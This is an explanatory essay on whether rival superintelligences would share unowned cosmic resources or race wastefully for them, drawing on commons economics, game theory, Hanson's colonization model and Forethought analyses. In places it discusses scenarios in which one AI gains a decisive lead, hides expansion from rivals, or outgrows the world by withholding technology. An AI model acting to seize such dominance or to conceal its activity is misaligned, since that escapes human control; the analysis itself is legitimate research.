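# Would rival superintelligences share resources or race to consume them?

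## Shared resources and when users hold back

Several AI systems far more capable than people may one day exist side by side, and they may all want the Sun's energy, the metal in asteroids, and the matter of other stars and galaxies. Nobody owns these resources. Writers disagree about whether such systems would divide them up or waste a good part of them in a race to get there first. Some expect the race and a great deal of waste. Others think that whoever expands first would take everything, that the rivals would foresee the waste and agree to share, or that even an unrestrained race would waste little. The arguments draw on economics, game theory and the physics of space travel, and much of the economics began with the study of shared pastures and fisheries.

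In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a multipolar world, several powers of comparable strength persist and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a world with a singleton, one decision-making power at the highest level that is strong enough to prevent any rival from arising. A world government could be a singleton, but in the usual story one AI project pulls ahead until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently.

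The resources that rival superintelligences would compete for look like common-pool resources. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by two properties: how hard it is to keep people from using them, and how much one person's use leaves less for others. Her examples of common-pool resources, which rank high on both, include fisheries, forests and groundwater. Food doesn't qualify because its owner can lock it up, nor does a weather forecast, because any number of people can use it without using it up.

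The cosmic commons is the unowned matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilization or an AI could reach. When one party uses some of it, such as by burning hydrogen, less is left for everyone else. It is less clear whether it would be hard to keep others from using a star, and people who disagree about how rival superintelligences would behave often disagree about this too.

### Hardin's pasture and the villages that kept theirs

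The biologist Garrett Hardin named the problem the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 essay, though the analogy is more than a century older. In such a tragedy, each user gains by taking more, and all end up worse off than if all had held back. Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it brings in, while all the herders share the loss of grass. So each keeps adding animals until the cattle have ruined the pasture. A herder who sees this coming does no better by holding back alone, since the others' cattle will eat whatever grass his leave.

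Hardin saw two ways out of the dilemma, central government or private property. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, call this an oversimplification. Hardin assumed that users were stuck with the existing rules, but many groups, including herders, had changed them. Those groups have not always succeeded, but neither have governments or private owners.

The best evidence that users can manage a shared resource by themselves comes from commons that lasted. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these arrangements was more than a hundred years old and the oldest more than a thousand. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed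 through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard to hide because the cows had to be counted anyway to work out each family's share of the cheese.

A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season might save a whole crop, and the fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker could gain. Most people still complied, even though no outside authority enforced the rules day to day. Ostrom attributes this to rules that made watching easy. Where farmers take turns with the water, the next in line is already waiting for the current one to finish, so each deters the other from cheating with no extra effort. By watching, a farmer also learns whether the others are complying, which he needs to know if he is willing to comply only as long as they do.

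The particular rules differed from place to place. Ostrom found seven conditions that the lasting systems had in common, and an eighth in the larger ones:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The limits on taking suit local conditions, and fit what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
- Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
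- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties are graduated, so that a minor offence draws a minor penalty.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to organize.
- In larger systems, smaller organizations nest inside bigger ones.

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary. She chose these cases because they had endured, so they show that restraint is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Restraint was also easier in these settings because families stayed for generations and expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and no one was vastly richer or more skilled than their neighbours.

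Maine's fisheries give a closer comparison between success and failure. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's rules, and they obey them. Officials governed the inshore groundfish from the top down, using models that the fishers did not believe. Compliance was low and the fishery declined. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules probably prevented a collapse but probably did not cause the boom in catches after 1986.

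Users can hold back in larger commons too. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the concentration of ozone-depleting gases levelled off, though no world government could enforce the treaty. Efforts to limit greenhouse gases had achieved nothing comparable when Dietz and colleagues wrote in 2003.

### When holding back pays

Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.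 Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Repetition can change this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that go on indefinitely. He noted that in an indefinite game, it is an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects, and then never cooperate again.

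A small example shows how much patience holding back takes. Suppose a stock of fish doubles every period, up to a cap of 100 units. If n users together take 50 of the 100 units each period, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and each user can take 50/n per period indefinitely. If one user also takes the 50 units meant to be left to regrow, it gets 50/n + 50 once, and no one gets anything after that.

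Which is worth more depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 saying how much a payoff one period later is worth now. An endless series of payments of 50/n is worth (50/n)/(1 − δ) today. So holding back pays when

(50/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 50/n + 50, which simplifies to δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

| Users | Each user's take per period | What a grabber gets, once | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
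| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.99 |

The single-user row shows that a sole owner would conserve the stock at any δ above 0.50, while two users need 0.67. The tragedy of the commons occurs between those two figures, where a sole owner would keep the fish alive but two users wipe them out. At δ = 0.6, for instance, the two users face a prisoner's dilemma: permanent restraint by both is worth 62.5 to each, grabbing alone is worth 75, both grabbing is worth 50 to each, and holding back while the other grabs is worth 25.

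At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 250 to each user, so a user who trusts the other to hold back is no longer tempted to grab the 75. But mutual grabbing is still an equilibrium. If the other user is about to take everything, whatever you leave is lost, so you do better by grabbing too, and each of you ends up with 50. Patience makes restraint possible, but the users still have to come to expect it of each other. Talking seems to help. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes, isolated and anonymous people took too much, and just letting them communicate reduced the overuse, which standard game theory had not predicted.

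The length of a period matters as much as the number of users. Someone who discounts at about 5% a year has a δ of 0.95 for a stock that doubles yearly, which is enough to sustain restraint among up to 19 users. If the stock takes ten years to double, δ drops to about 0.60, and even two users are too many. Clear boundaries, Ostrom's first condition, keep n down. They also keep δ up, because a user who fears that strangers will take next year's harvest has little reason to leave it.

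Real users can also take slightly more than agreed, and the others often cannot tell who did it. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) models a fishery in which users see the total harvest but not each other's catches, and fish cost more to catch as they become scarce. Because no one can identify the cheat, the whole group responds to an overharvest by fishing the stock down at a loss for one period, then letting it recover and cooperating again. If anyone shirks the punishment, it starts over. This threat can sustain cooperation under certain conditions on patience, growth, price and group size. In the paper's numerical example, cooperation was easier with four users than with three because each bore less of the cost of punishing, but in still larger groups this benefit was outweighed by each user's smaller share of the resource.

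### What might be different for AI systems

Patience is the most obvious difference, and it favours restraint. An AI has no natural lifespan, and one that cares about the far future could have a δ very close to 1, enough to sustain restraint among thousands of users in the fish example. But a chance that the game will end has the same effect as discounting, as Nash pointed out. An AI that sees a 10% risk each period of shutdown, replacement or conquest has an effective δ of 0.9 at best, however much it cares about the future, and that is enough to sustain restraint among nine users.

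A fast system can spot a violation quickly, but it can also strip a resource before slower parties respond. Dietz and colleagues list moderate rates of change among the conditions that make a commons easier to govern. Speed may also weaken an AI's reason to conserve. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, discounts by the time it experiences, and values each experienced year at 0.999 of the one before, then its discount factor δ for a stock that takes one calendar year to regrow is about 0.37, too low for a sole owner to conserve it. No one knows whether an AI would discount that way, and one that discounted by the calendar, or not at all, would not have this problem.

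Copying makes it unclear what n counts. A million copies that share one aim may behave as a single user, which would help. But if a rule gives each copy its own share, every party has a reason to make more copies. Törbel's villagers blocked a similar trick by tying cow rights to winter fodder, which a family could not increase just by acquiring more cows. AIs would need to tie shares to something equally hard to multiply.

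Monitoring might be much easier among AIs that can inspect each other's code than it was in any village. An AI might be able to tell from a rival's code what it is going to do, while Ostrom's farmers could see only what a neighbour did with the water. Some researchers have proposed agreements that depend on this kind of inspection, which helps only if the rival is actually running the code it shows.

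The gaps in power could be far larger than in any of Ostrom's villages, which is probably the most serious difference. Dietz and colleagues observe that powerful users can ignore the rules of a commons or rewrite them to suit themselves. In the fish example, a user strong enough to take the whole stock and keep the others away doesn't need their cooperation. As sole owner, it would still conserve the fish at any δ above 0.50, but the others would get nothing. A singleton could therefore avoid wasting resources without sharing them.

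### A pasture regrows, a star is taken once

Everything so far assumes that the resource grows back. If the stock multiplies by g each period instead of doubling, and the users take only the growth, the same algebra gives δ ≥ n/(n + g − 1). For two users, the threshold is 0.95 when the stock grows 10% a period and 0.995 when it grows 1%. With no growth, the threshold is 1, which no user who discounts the future even slightly can meet, because there is no future harvest to protect.

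Much of the cosmic commons consists of things like unclaimed stars and asteroids, which can each have only one first claimant and whose matter does not replenish itself. A pasture is different because the grass grows back each spring and the same herders return to it. Sunlight is a mixed case. It keeps arriving however much anyone collected yesterday, but there is limited room for collectors around the Sun, and a party that fills that room may keep it.

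Competition can be wasteful even when users cannot deplete the resource. In *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko give the example of trees competing for light in a forest. The amount of light stays the same however tall the trees grow, but a tree that puts energy into its trunk has less for seeds, and each tree must grow tall because its neighbours do. The stand as a whole would produce more if all the trees stayed short. But Rankin and colleagues see no tragedy if one plant takes all the light and produces as much as the whole group would have, however badly the losing plants fare.

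In space, rivals could use up resources trying to arrive first. Suppose two AIs want a star system worth 100. If both travel slowly, they split it and get 50 each. Travelling fast uses up resources worth 20. If only one travels fast, it takes the whole system and nets 80, while the other gets nothing. If both travel fast, they split the system and net 30 each. Each AI does better by travelling fast whatever the other does, but both would do better if both travelled slowly, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled interstellar colonization as a race that uses up resources in roughly this way. Patience would not help the AIs cooperate here, because there is no second round in which to punish the one that hurried.

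Because there are so many stars, rivals might meet repeatedly. That may restore some of the reason for restraint, if a party that grabs one star can expect to lose something at the next. This works less well if early claims make the winner too strong to punish, or if the rivals expand in different directions and seldom meet. Restraint is also harder to sustain if both sides know which claim will be the last. At the last star there is no future to protect, so both grab. Knowing that, both grab at the one before, and so on back to the first. The players in Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds did not behave this way, which Nash attributed to people's inability to reason backwards through so many moves. A superintelligence presumably could, but this reasoning cannot start if neither side knows which claim will be the last.

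Rivals might also deal with each other over things other than their claims to resources. In the villages Ostrom studied, a reputation for honesty in one matter helped people in all the others, and cheats still had to live near the people they had cheated. Two AIs that trade, or that could do each other lasting harm, would likewise have something to lose by cheating over a star, even if neither would ever contest it again. They would have much less to lose if they shared only a frontier and were light-years apart.

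## The case that rivals would use up what they compete for

Much of the worry about a wasteful race in space goes back to *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which modeled how colonists would behave if whoever reached a star system first could keep it. Hanson was thinking about aliens rather than AI. Astronomers see huge amounts of matter and starlight that nobody seems to be using, and he wanted to know whether a wave of colonists could have passed through and left the sky looking like that.

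The model doesn't depend on biology, though. Its colonists are whatever travels in a probe, a spacecraft that settles a new star system and builds more probes there. Hanson calls the probe a seed and its destination an oasis, which could be a star, a comet or anything else with concentrated resources.

### What the model assumes

Hanson assumes that the first probe to land in an unsettled system gets it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights there against probes traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists' values vary, or can change from one generation to the next, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. Finally, he assumes that the wave of colonization has been spreading long enough, without meeting another wave, for selection to have determined which colonists are at the front.

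Selection works here much as it does in biology. Whatever the initial mix of slow and fast colonists, only the fast ones remain at the front after enough generations. The problem differs from Hardin's pasture, where the herders could all agree to stop. In Hanson's model, an agreement among nearly all the colonists changes little at the front if a few fast ones don't join.

To keep the mathematics manageable, Hanson also assumes that star systems are all alike and evenly spread (he later allows for different types), that technology no longer improves, and that probes fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring systems. He assumes too that a probe that finds its target occupied is too worn out to try another. Unchanging technology is plausible after a very long time, when colonists have tried most of the designs that physics allows. It is much less plausible at the start of the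 process, which Hanson lists among the things that need more work.

### Why one probe per colony survives

The central quantity is generational growth, G, the number of probes that one colony can expect to deliver alive to the next place:

G = R / (C · A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has accumulated by launch, minus what it used for the launch facility. Each additional probe requires C resources, so the colony can send R/C probes. A is the number of probes it must launch for one to arrive on average. A rises with distance because dust grains, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy probes along the way.

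A lineage of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T, where x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time from one landing to the next. T includes the years a colony spends building as well as the years its probes spend in flight. The lineage that holds the front is the one that solves this problem:

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

If G is below 1, the lineage shrinks and dies out. If G is above 1, each colony delivers more probes than it needs to replace itself, and it could trade the surplus for speed by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther. Eventually some colony does, and its descendants pull ahead to become the new front. This can continue until G falls to 1. So at a stable leading edge, only one probe per colony survives on average to found another colony, no matter how many each colony launches.

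To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a colony needs ten years to gather the resources for its first probe. The number it can build then doubles every year until year 40, when the easy resources run out, and every five years after that. Probes fly at half the speed of light, and each light-year of flight destroys half of those still intact. The third column below gives the distance at which one probe is left.

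| Launch year | Probes sent | Distance flown (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 1 million | 20 | 70 | 0.286 |
| 40 | 1 billion | 30 | 100 | 0.300 |
| 45 | 2 billion | 31 | 107 | 0.290 |
| 60 | 17 billion | 34 | 128 | 0.266 |

The colonies that launch in year 40 win, and each loses all but one of its billion probes. A more cautious lineage could send a billion probes per colony only 29 light-years. Two of them would survive, so the lineage would multiply, but it would advance at 0.296 of light speed and gradually fall behind.

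The rule of one survivor is exact only for a flat front. When the front is a growing sphere, each generation has more space to fill, so the colonists who stay at the front have to travel slightly slower so that more of their probes survive.

### A trillion probes or a million better ones

Losses on this scale make tougher probes extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year flown, a probe's chance of survival falls exponentially with distance. A probe with a one-in-a-million chance of surviving some stretch of space would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving a stretch twice as long.

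Doubling the probe's penetrating power, which Hanson calls hardness, halves its risk per light-year. The double stretch is then only as dangerous as the single stretch was before, and one in a million probes gets through. The formula is A = e^(mx), where m is the risk per light-year and x is the distance in light-years, so halving m reduces A to its square root, e^(mx/2).

A colony that needed a trillion plain probes therefore needs only a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand if it can double their hardness again. The first doubling would justify using up to a million times the resources on each probe, and the second would justify up to another thousandfold increase. Even a 1% reduction in the risk per light-year would justify using about 30% more resources on each probe.

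Under Hanson's result, the front could be a swarm of probes that each use few resources or a small number that each use a great deal, depending on how many resources it takes to harden a probe. Either way, the colony uses all of R to launch them, since anything it kept back could have gone toward more speed. The same square-root rule would apply to any innovation that halved the risk everywhere along the route.

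### When the race starts

In the example, the colonies that launched in year 20 or 30 lost to those that waited until year 40. As long as a colony's resources double every year, each extra year of waiting lets its probes go one light-year farther, which more than makes up for the delay. Hanson proves more generally that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until growth at home has begun to slow. He gets the same result, under slightly different conditions, for colonists anywhere in a steadily travelling wave.

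Economic growth on Earth has sped up over the long run, and Hanson infers that colonists with frontier values would not leave the solar system in earnest until that trend had reversed. This contradicts the usual picture of a race, in which everyone leaves as soon as they can build a ship. His inference assumes that the first colonists would resemble the ones selection eventually favours, or at least want their descendants to be among them. If two rival superintelligences wanted that, they would build up at home while growth was still accelerating. They might well compete over the Sun and the asteroids, but they would not yet send probes to other stars.

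The model doesn't account for the possibility that a rival attacks or seizes the launch sites during those years. It also leaves out improvements in technology, which might be another reason to wait, since a better probe launched later can overtake a worse one.

### What the fire leaves behind

The same arithmetic determines what the colonists leave unused. In the example, the front moves at 0.3 of light speed, so a colony that launches a year late is 0.3 light-years behind. Its probes have to fly 0.75 light-years farther to catch up, because the front keeps moving during the extra year and a half of flight. The colony needs 68% more probes for one to survive the extra distance, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if its resources grow by more than 68% in that year.

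Frontier colonists act as if their discount factor were about 0.6 a year for anything that has to stay where it is. In the fish example, a colonist who was the sole owner of a stock would let it regrow if it doubled every year, but would take all of it if it grew by only half. This discount factor results from selection rather than choice, because more patient colonists are no longer at the front. But Hanson shows that in a travelling wave they would wait any length of time for a return that keeps pace with the front.

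Random setbacks eventually make most colonies fall behind, and the systems ahead of them fill up. Colonists who have fallen behind stay longer at each system, settle for poorer ones, and send more probes at lower speeds. But they will accept only so slow a growth rate, and Hanson finds that some fraction of systems is never colonized. If launching probes has slowed growth at home, anyone still there wants to leave as soon as possible.

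The colonists would leave behind whatever takes too long to exploit. Building collectors around a star to catch most of its light, or extracting much of its mass, could easily be too slow to interest them. Hanson started from the puzzling result of a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that local matter was intercepting less than 1% of each star's light. Barrow and Tipler had predicted in 1986 that a wave of colonization would exhaust all material resources behind it. If so, the survey is hard to reconcile with any wave having passed. On Hanson's account, a wave could have passed and left the stars in this state, though he also expects it to leave debris and a visible wall of activity somewhere in the distance.

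Hanson's model implies that competitors would use up only the resources they could use quickly, though the title suggests they would burn up the whole cosmos. He compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that turns the kindling to charcoal and ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The damage depends on how much can be used quickly, and he never estimates the share lost. If a colony could turn a whole star into probes within a few decades, nearly everything would be used up. If it could quickly reach only some asteroids and a little sunlight, nearly all of the star's matter would remain.

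Hanson's model also doesn't show a tragedy of the commons in the full sense, because it covers only the race. To show one, he would have had to compare the race with what a single owner, or a group bound by an agreement, would have done with the same stars. Colonists who want only to be at the front may not see any of the resources they use as wasted. Most of the loss falls on everyone who would have wanted something else from those resources, probably including the people or AIs who sent out the first probes.

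It is also unclear how long the leftovers would stay unused. A slower wave of colonists with different values might follow the first and live on what it had passed over. Hanson says that leaving out such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He notes that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first one's speed, would reach less than half its volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49, though that would still be a great deal of space.

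### The era when coordination could still work

Ten years later, Hanson's book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) applied the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. He gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of those descendants well. People who cite the model as a forecast of what rivals would do are claiming more than he did.

The chapter describes life at the front as poor despite its technology. Colonists spend almost nothing on luxuries, because any who did would have fallen behind, and they don't care what state they leave a system in. Hanson assumes that the resources used between one launch and the next cannot quickly be put to other uses. He also assumes that settling one system does little to help its neighbours, unlike on a frontier on Earth, where the first settlers might clear paths that help those who follow and so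 offset some of the waste caused by their hurry.

Behind the front, the picture is more hopeful than it was in 1998. If a few colonists at some systems give up the chase and stay, they can develop what is left and send probes to the empty systems nearby. Soon, on the chapter's timescale, nearly all the systems in the region are "lively and full". Hanson thinks some colonists will probably stay, because selection at the front works only weakly against leaving a few behind. He also assumes that even a moderately developed system takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer, so those who stay could keep what they have. Long-range weapons might destroy a system but would not give the attacker its resources.

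Who ends up with most of the stars would then depend on which frontier lineages happened to leave people behind, and where. Selection doesn't determine this, and Hanson expects the result to be somewhat arbitrary. The race would still have used up the resources quickest to exploit, but the permanent loss would be smaller than if the regions behind the front stayed empty.

According to the chapter, all of this could be prevented during one crucial era, which begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. As long as the home system is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth at home slows, colonists who break away have technology as good as their pursuers' and a head start that their pursuers cannot make up. Threats and rewards from the home system then reach the colonization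 front too late to matter. If enough colonists with different enough aims are moving away fast enough by then, it is too late to coordinate them.

According to Hanson's earlier result, colonists with frontier values want to leave when growth at home slows, which is also when the home system loses its ability to stop them. An agreement and some means of enforcing it would therefore have to be in place before the temptation to break it peaked. During the boom, however, the agreement might seem unnecessary because nobody would be leaving in earnest yet.

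Hanson thinks one or two colonists who wanted to win at any cost could be enough to start the race, given enough generations. His whole evolutionary approach depends on enough variety, enough generations, and enough stability of character from one generation to the next. The chapter simply assumes that no probe can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. If one could, there might be too few generations for selection to work.

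AI systems might meet these conditions differently from people. If a superintelligence could copy its aims into every probe without error, its own lineage would have no variation in aims for selection to act on. Selection would still act between two superintelligences with different aims, and it would favour the aims best suited to fast expansion. The extreme case is a superintelligence with locust-like values, which wants expansion and consumption for their own sake and has no further use for the resources.

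### What control would cost

Hanson has come to worry at least as much about a central power strong enough to prevent the race as about the race itself. In his post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he expects a world government to form within a few centuries and address problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and drift in values. Independent colonies would threaten its policies on all of these, because they could change the rules locally and then outcompete the home system. Artificial life would make the threat more urgent by speeding up natural selection.

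A government in that position could try to control its colonies tightly, but distance makes this very difficult, and a single lasting escape could undo its success everywhere else. The chance of an escape grows with the number of colonies and the distance between them. Hanson therefore thinks such a government would be strongly tempted to ban colonization beyond some manageable limit. The ban would put its civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had been expanding. But he estimates that such a meeting is about a billion years away, so it probably wouldn't matter much to the government compared with its immediate concerns.

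In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson calls a stable and restrictive world government the biggest long-run obstacle to spreading to the stars, ahead of a catastrophe that ends civilization on Earth for good. If it prevented expansion, the resources of space would go unused. He thinks the trend towards such a government would probably continue if AIs with human-level abilities came to dominate society. A reader commented on the post that none of his scenarios looked permanent enough to last half a billion years, so there would be further attempts to expand. That objection seems fair for a human government, but weaker for an AI that could keep its aims fixed and had no rivals left.

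Good administration would not necessarily help. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world government run by futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies by betting on which will best achieve an agreed goal. Such a government might get humanity to the stars if it had a long-term goal that required civilization to survive. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep residents content, it might suppress rivals very effectively while a comfortable population gradually died out.

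Hanson's possible endings include expansion under permanent rules, a middle option between a free-for-all and a ban. He lists it for completeness and considers it "crazy hard". He has in mind a government on Earth trying to bind distant colonies. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes local enforcement instead in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Each probe would carry a superintelligent AI able to stop its colony from seizing other people's systems or launching wasteful races. If that worked, two of the assumptions behind Hanson's race would fail, because property rights would hold at the frontier and colonies would not be free to do as they liked. Forethought lists burning the cosmic commons among the dangers of unregulated expansion, but considers it "pretty unclear" how much the race would waste.

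## The case that the first to expand would take everything

Hanson's colonists race without end, but other writers expect someone to win, possibly before anyone leaves the solar system. On this view, whoever first turned unclaimed resources into factories and power plants could use those to claim more, and would soon be too far ahead to catch.

The argument depends on whether a claimant uses the resources it seizes to seize more. If an AI mines an asteroid and turns the metal into a monument, it has consumed the metal and is no better placed to take the next asteroid. If it builds mining robots instead, it may be able to take several more next year. In the earlier fish example, users could only consume what they took, since grabbing the whole stock didn't help them catch anything else.

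Investment also changes the effect of patience, which encouraged restraint when the stock could regrow. If nobody owns the asteroids and the first builder can keep building, an AI that cares about the far future gains the most from starting early. But less may go to waste, because the winner can melt down its robots and reuse the metal after the expansion.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two AIs begin with the same equipment and reinvest everything they make, so that each doubles its capacity every D years. If one starts L years before the other, it will be 2^(L/D) times as large as its rival for as long as both keep growing. This ratio depends only on how many times the leader doubles before its rival starts.

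| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to rival, three-month lead | Leader's size relative to rival, one-year lead | Leader's share of a limited space, one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | about 4,000 | 99.98% |
| 3 months | 2 | 16 | 94% |
| 1 year | 1.19 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 years | 1.04 | 1.15 | 53% |

The last column gives the leader's share if both rivals keep doubling until together they fill some limited space, such as the orbits around the Sun. With a one-year lead, the leader gets practically everything at the top of the table and barely more than half at the bottom.

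Estimates of the doubling time span most of this range. Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth* reports an estimate of about one year for an economy that reproduces itself with free labour. The estimate comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to *The industrial explosion*. At the fast extreme, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling every week. At that speed, a one-month lead would make the leader about 20 times as large as its rival.

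But a rival with the same technology wouldn't wait a year to start expanding. At monthly doubling, it would give up twelve doublings, about as much growth as an economy expanding by 3% a year achieves in 280 years. So L has to come from something that stops the rival from starting, most likely a gap in technology. If the leading AI projects are only a few months apart, the three-month column applies, and in it the leader dominates only if capacity doubles in about a month or less.

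The rival might also fail to notice that the race had begun. Thin solar panels turned edge-on to Earth would be very hard to see, and anyone mining an asteroid would have an innocent reason to build some. But anyone hiding such a mine would first have to develop self-reproducing machines that work in deep space, and an effort on that scale would be hard to hide.

### Growth that speeds up

Steady doubling preserves a lead without widening it. The lead widens only if the larger party grows faster, and Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which in turn produces more output. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, though he notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

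In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, it might initially grow at 6% a year while the smaller grows at 3%. The larger would then be 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 10 years, 11 times after 15, and 26 times after 16. Its output would become infinite before year 17, so the formula can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

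Trade complicates this, because when countries trade extensively, their growth is more like that of a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc can outgrow the others by refusing to trade only if it produces more than half of world output. Forethought considers it plausible that whoever leads in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

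Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, the United States would have to work out for itself how the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print advanced chips. But a leader whose economy doubled every year, or every few weeks, could soon make up the loss. Even if everyone's output fell by two thirds, the leader would still have more than half of what remained.

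A bloc that did this would also set a precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects to be among those 25 has a reason not to join the bloc. A shared ideology might hold a bloc of countries together, and a government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Rival superintelligences with different aims might have nothing similar to hold them together, but a single one with more than half of all capacity would not need allies.

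### How quickly rivals could copy

The Forethought article presents laggards' ability to copy as the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. A leader in AI would also have strong commercial reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are abroad, so its companies would earn the most by having their AIs direct production there. If an American AI shows a German factory how to build self-replicating robots, both the first generation of robots and the next will be in Germany.

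Rivals may not be able to keep up by copying if the leader advances fast enough. Suppose engineers need six months to take a product apart and learn to make it. If the leader is advancing at a hundred times the usual rate, the product will by then be behind by what would normally be 50 years of progress. A rival with advanced AI of its own could copy much faster, perhaps fast enough to keep up, so rivals with neither the leader's AI nor anything close to it would be in the worst position.

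The article tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Governments would find that hard because they would have to block profitable sales by their own companies. A single company could more easily turn down deals that helped its rivals, and a superintelligence would presumably find it easier still.

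But a company would start from a much smaller base. In the article's example, a company owns $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world in time, the company would have to double its machinery every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson first wrote that he would bet against growth that fast immediately after AI reaches human-level abilities. He later added that it looked more plausible if the company's AI had already improved itself a great deal.

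### Claiming the Sun's energy

The same article proposes seizing unclaimed resources as another route to dominance. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took over the rest of the solar system would dwarf any country that stayed on Earth.

Expanding into space first would turn a modest lead into dominance only if the leader could claim far more of the resources there than its share of world output. If a country with 60% of the world's output claims 60% of the solar system, its share hasn't changed. But even a proportional claim could make a temporary advantage permanent. Technology eventually reaches its limits, and laggards who still have resources of their own can then catch up. But if the leader has 90% of world output when it expands into space, and claims 90% of the resources there, it keeps that share after everyone else has learned to build the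 same machines.

Collecting sunlight is the most plausible case in which a superintelligence with a small lead could take nearly everything. Solar panels in orbit around the Sun, called a Dyson swarm, could power asteroid mining for material to make more panels. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much, so energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. A swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light would collect about 2 million times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and 20 billion times as much as people use now.

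Nearly all of the construction would happen at the end. If the swarm doubled every year, starting from humanity's present energy use, it would catch only about 0.1% of the sunlight after 34 years, then need ten more years to catch the rest. Rivals might see little reason for alarm during most of the build-up, even as catching up became more expensive. If the leader began with equipment worth $500 million, a rival that began four years later and grew at the same rate would have to start with $8 billion worth to match it.

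The first power to fill the limited room around the Sun may not be able to keep it. Panels closer to the Sun can shade those farther out, and they need much less material, because a shell at a tenth of the distance has a hundredth of the area. A latecomer could therefore take the leader's light by building inside the leader's swarm of panels. The leader could respond by building closer still, until heat stopped them both. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a flat black panel that radiated from both sides would reach about 770°C, hot enough to melt aluminium. Shading favours whoever can make panels that work nearest the Sun, and that may not be whoever started first. It also makes sunlight harder for several powers to share unless they agree on who may build where.

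The contest might be decided on Earth, before anyone expands into space. Earth receives nearly 10,000 times as much energy in sunlight as people use, so energy use could double about 13 times here, though waste heat would probably stop growth sooner. If growth speeds up as economies get larger, one party could gain an overwhelming lead during those doublings and then expand into space without needing to hurry. Space matters more to the outcome if several powers are still roughly equal when they run short of room to grow on Earth, or if a weaker power goes to space first while the others concentrate on growing on Earth.

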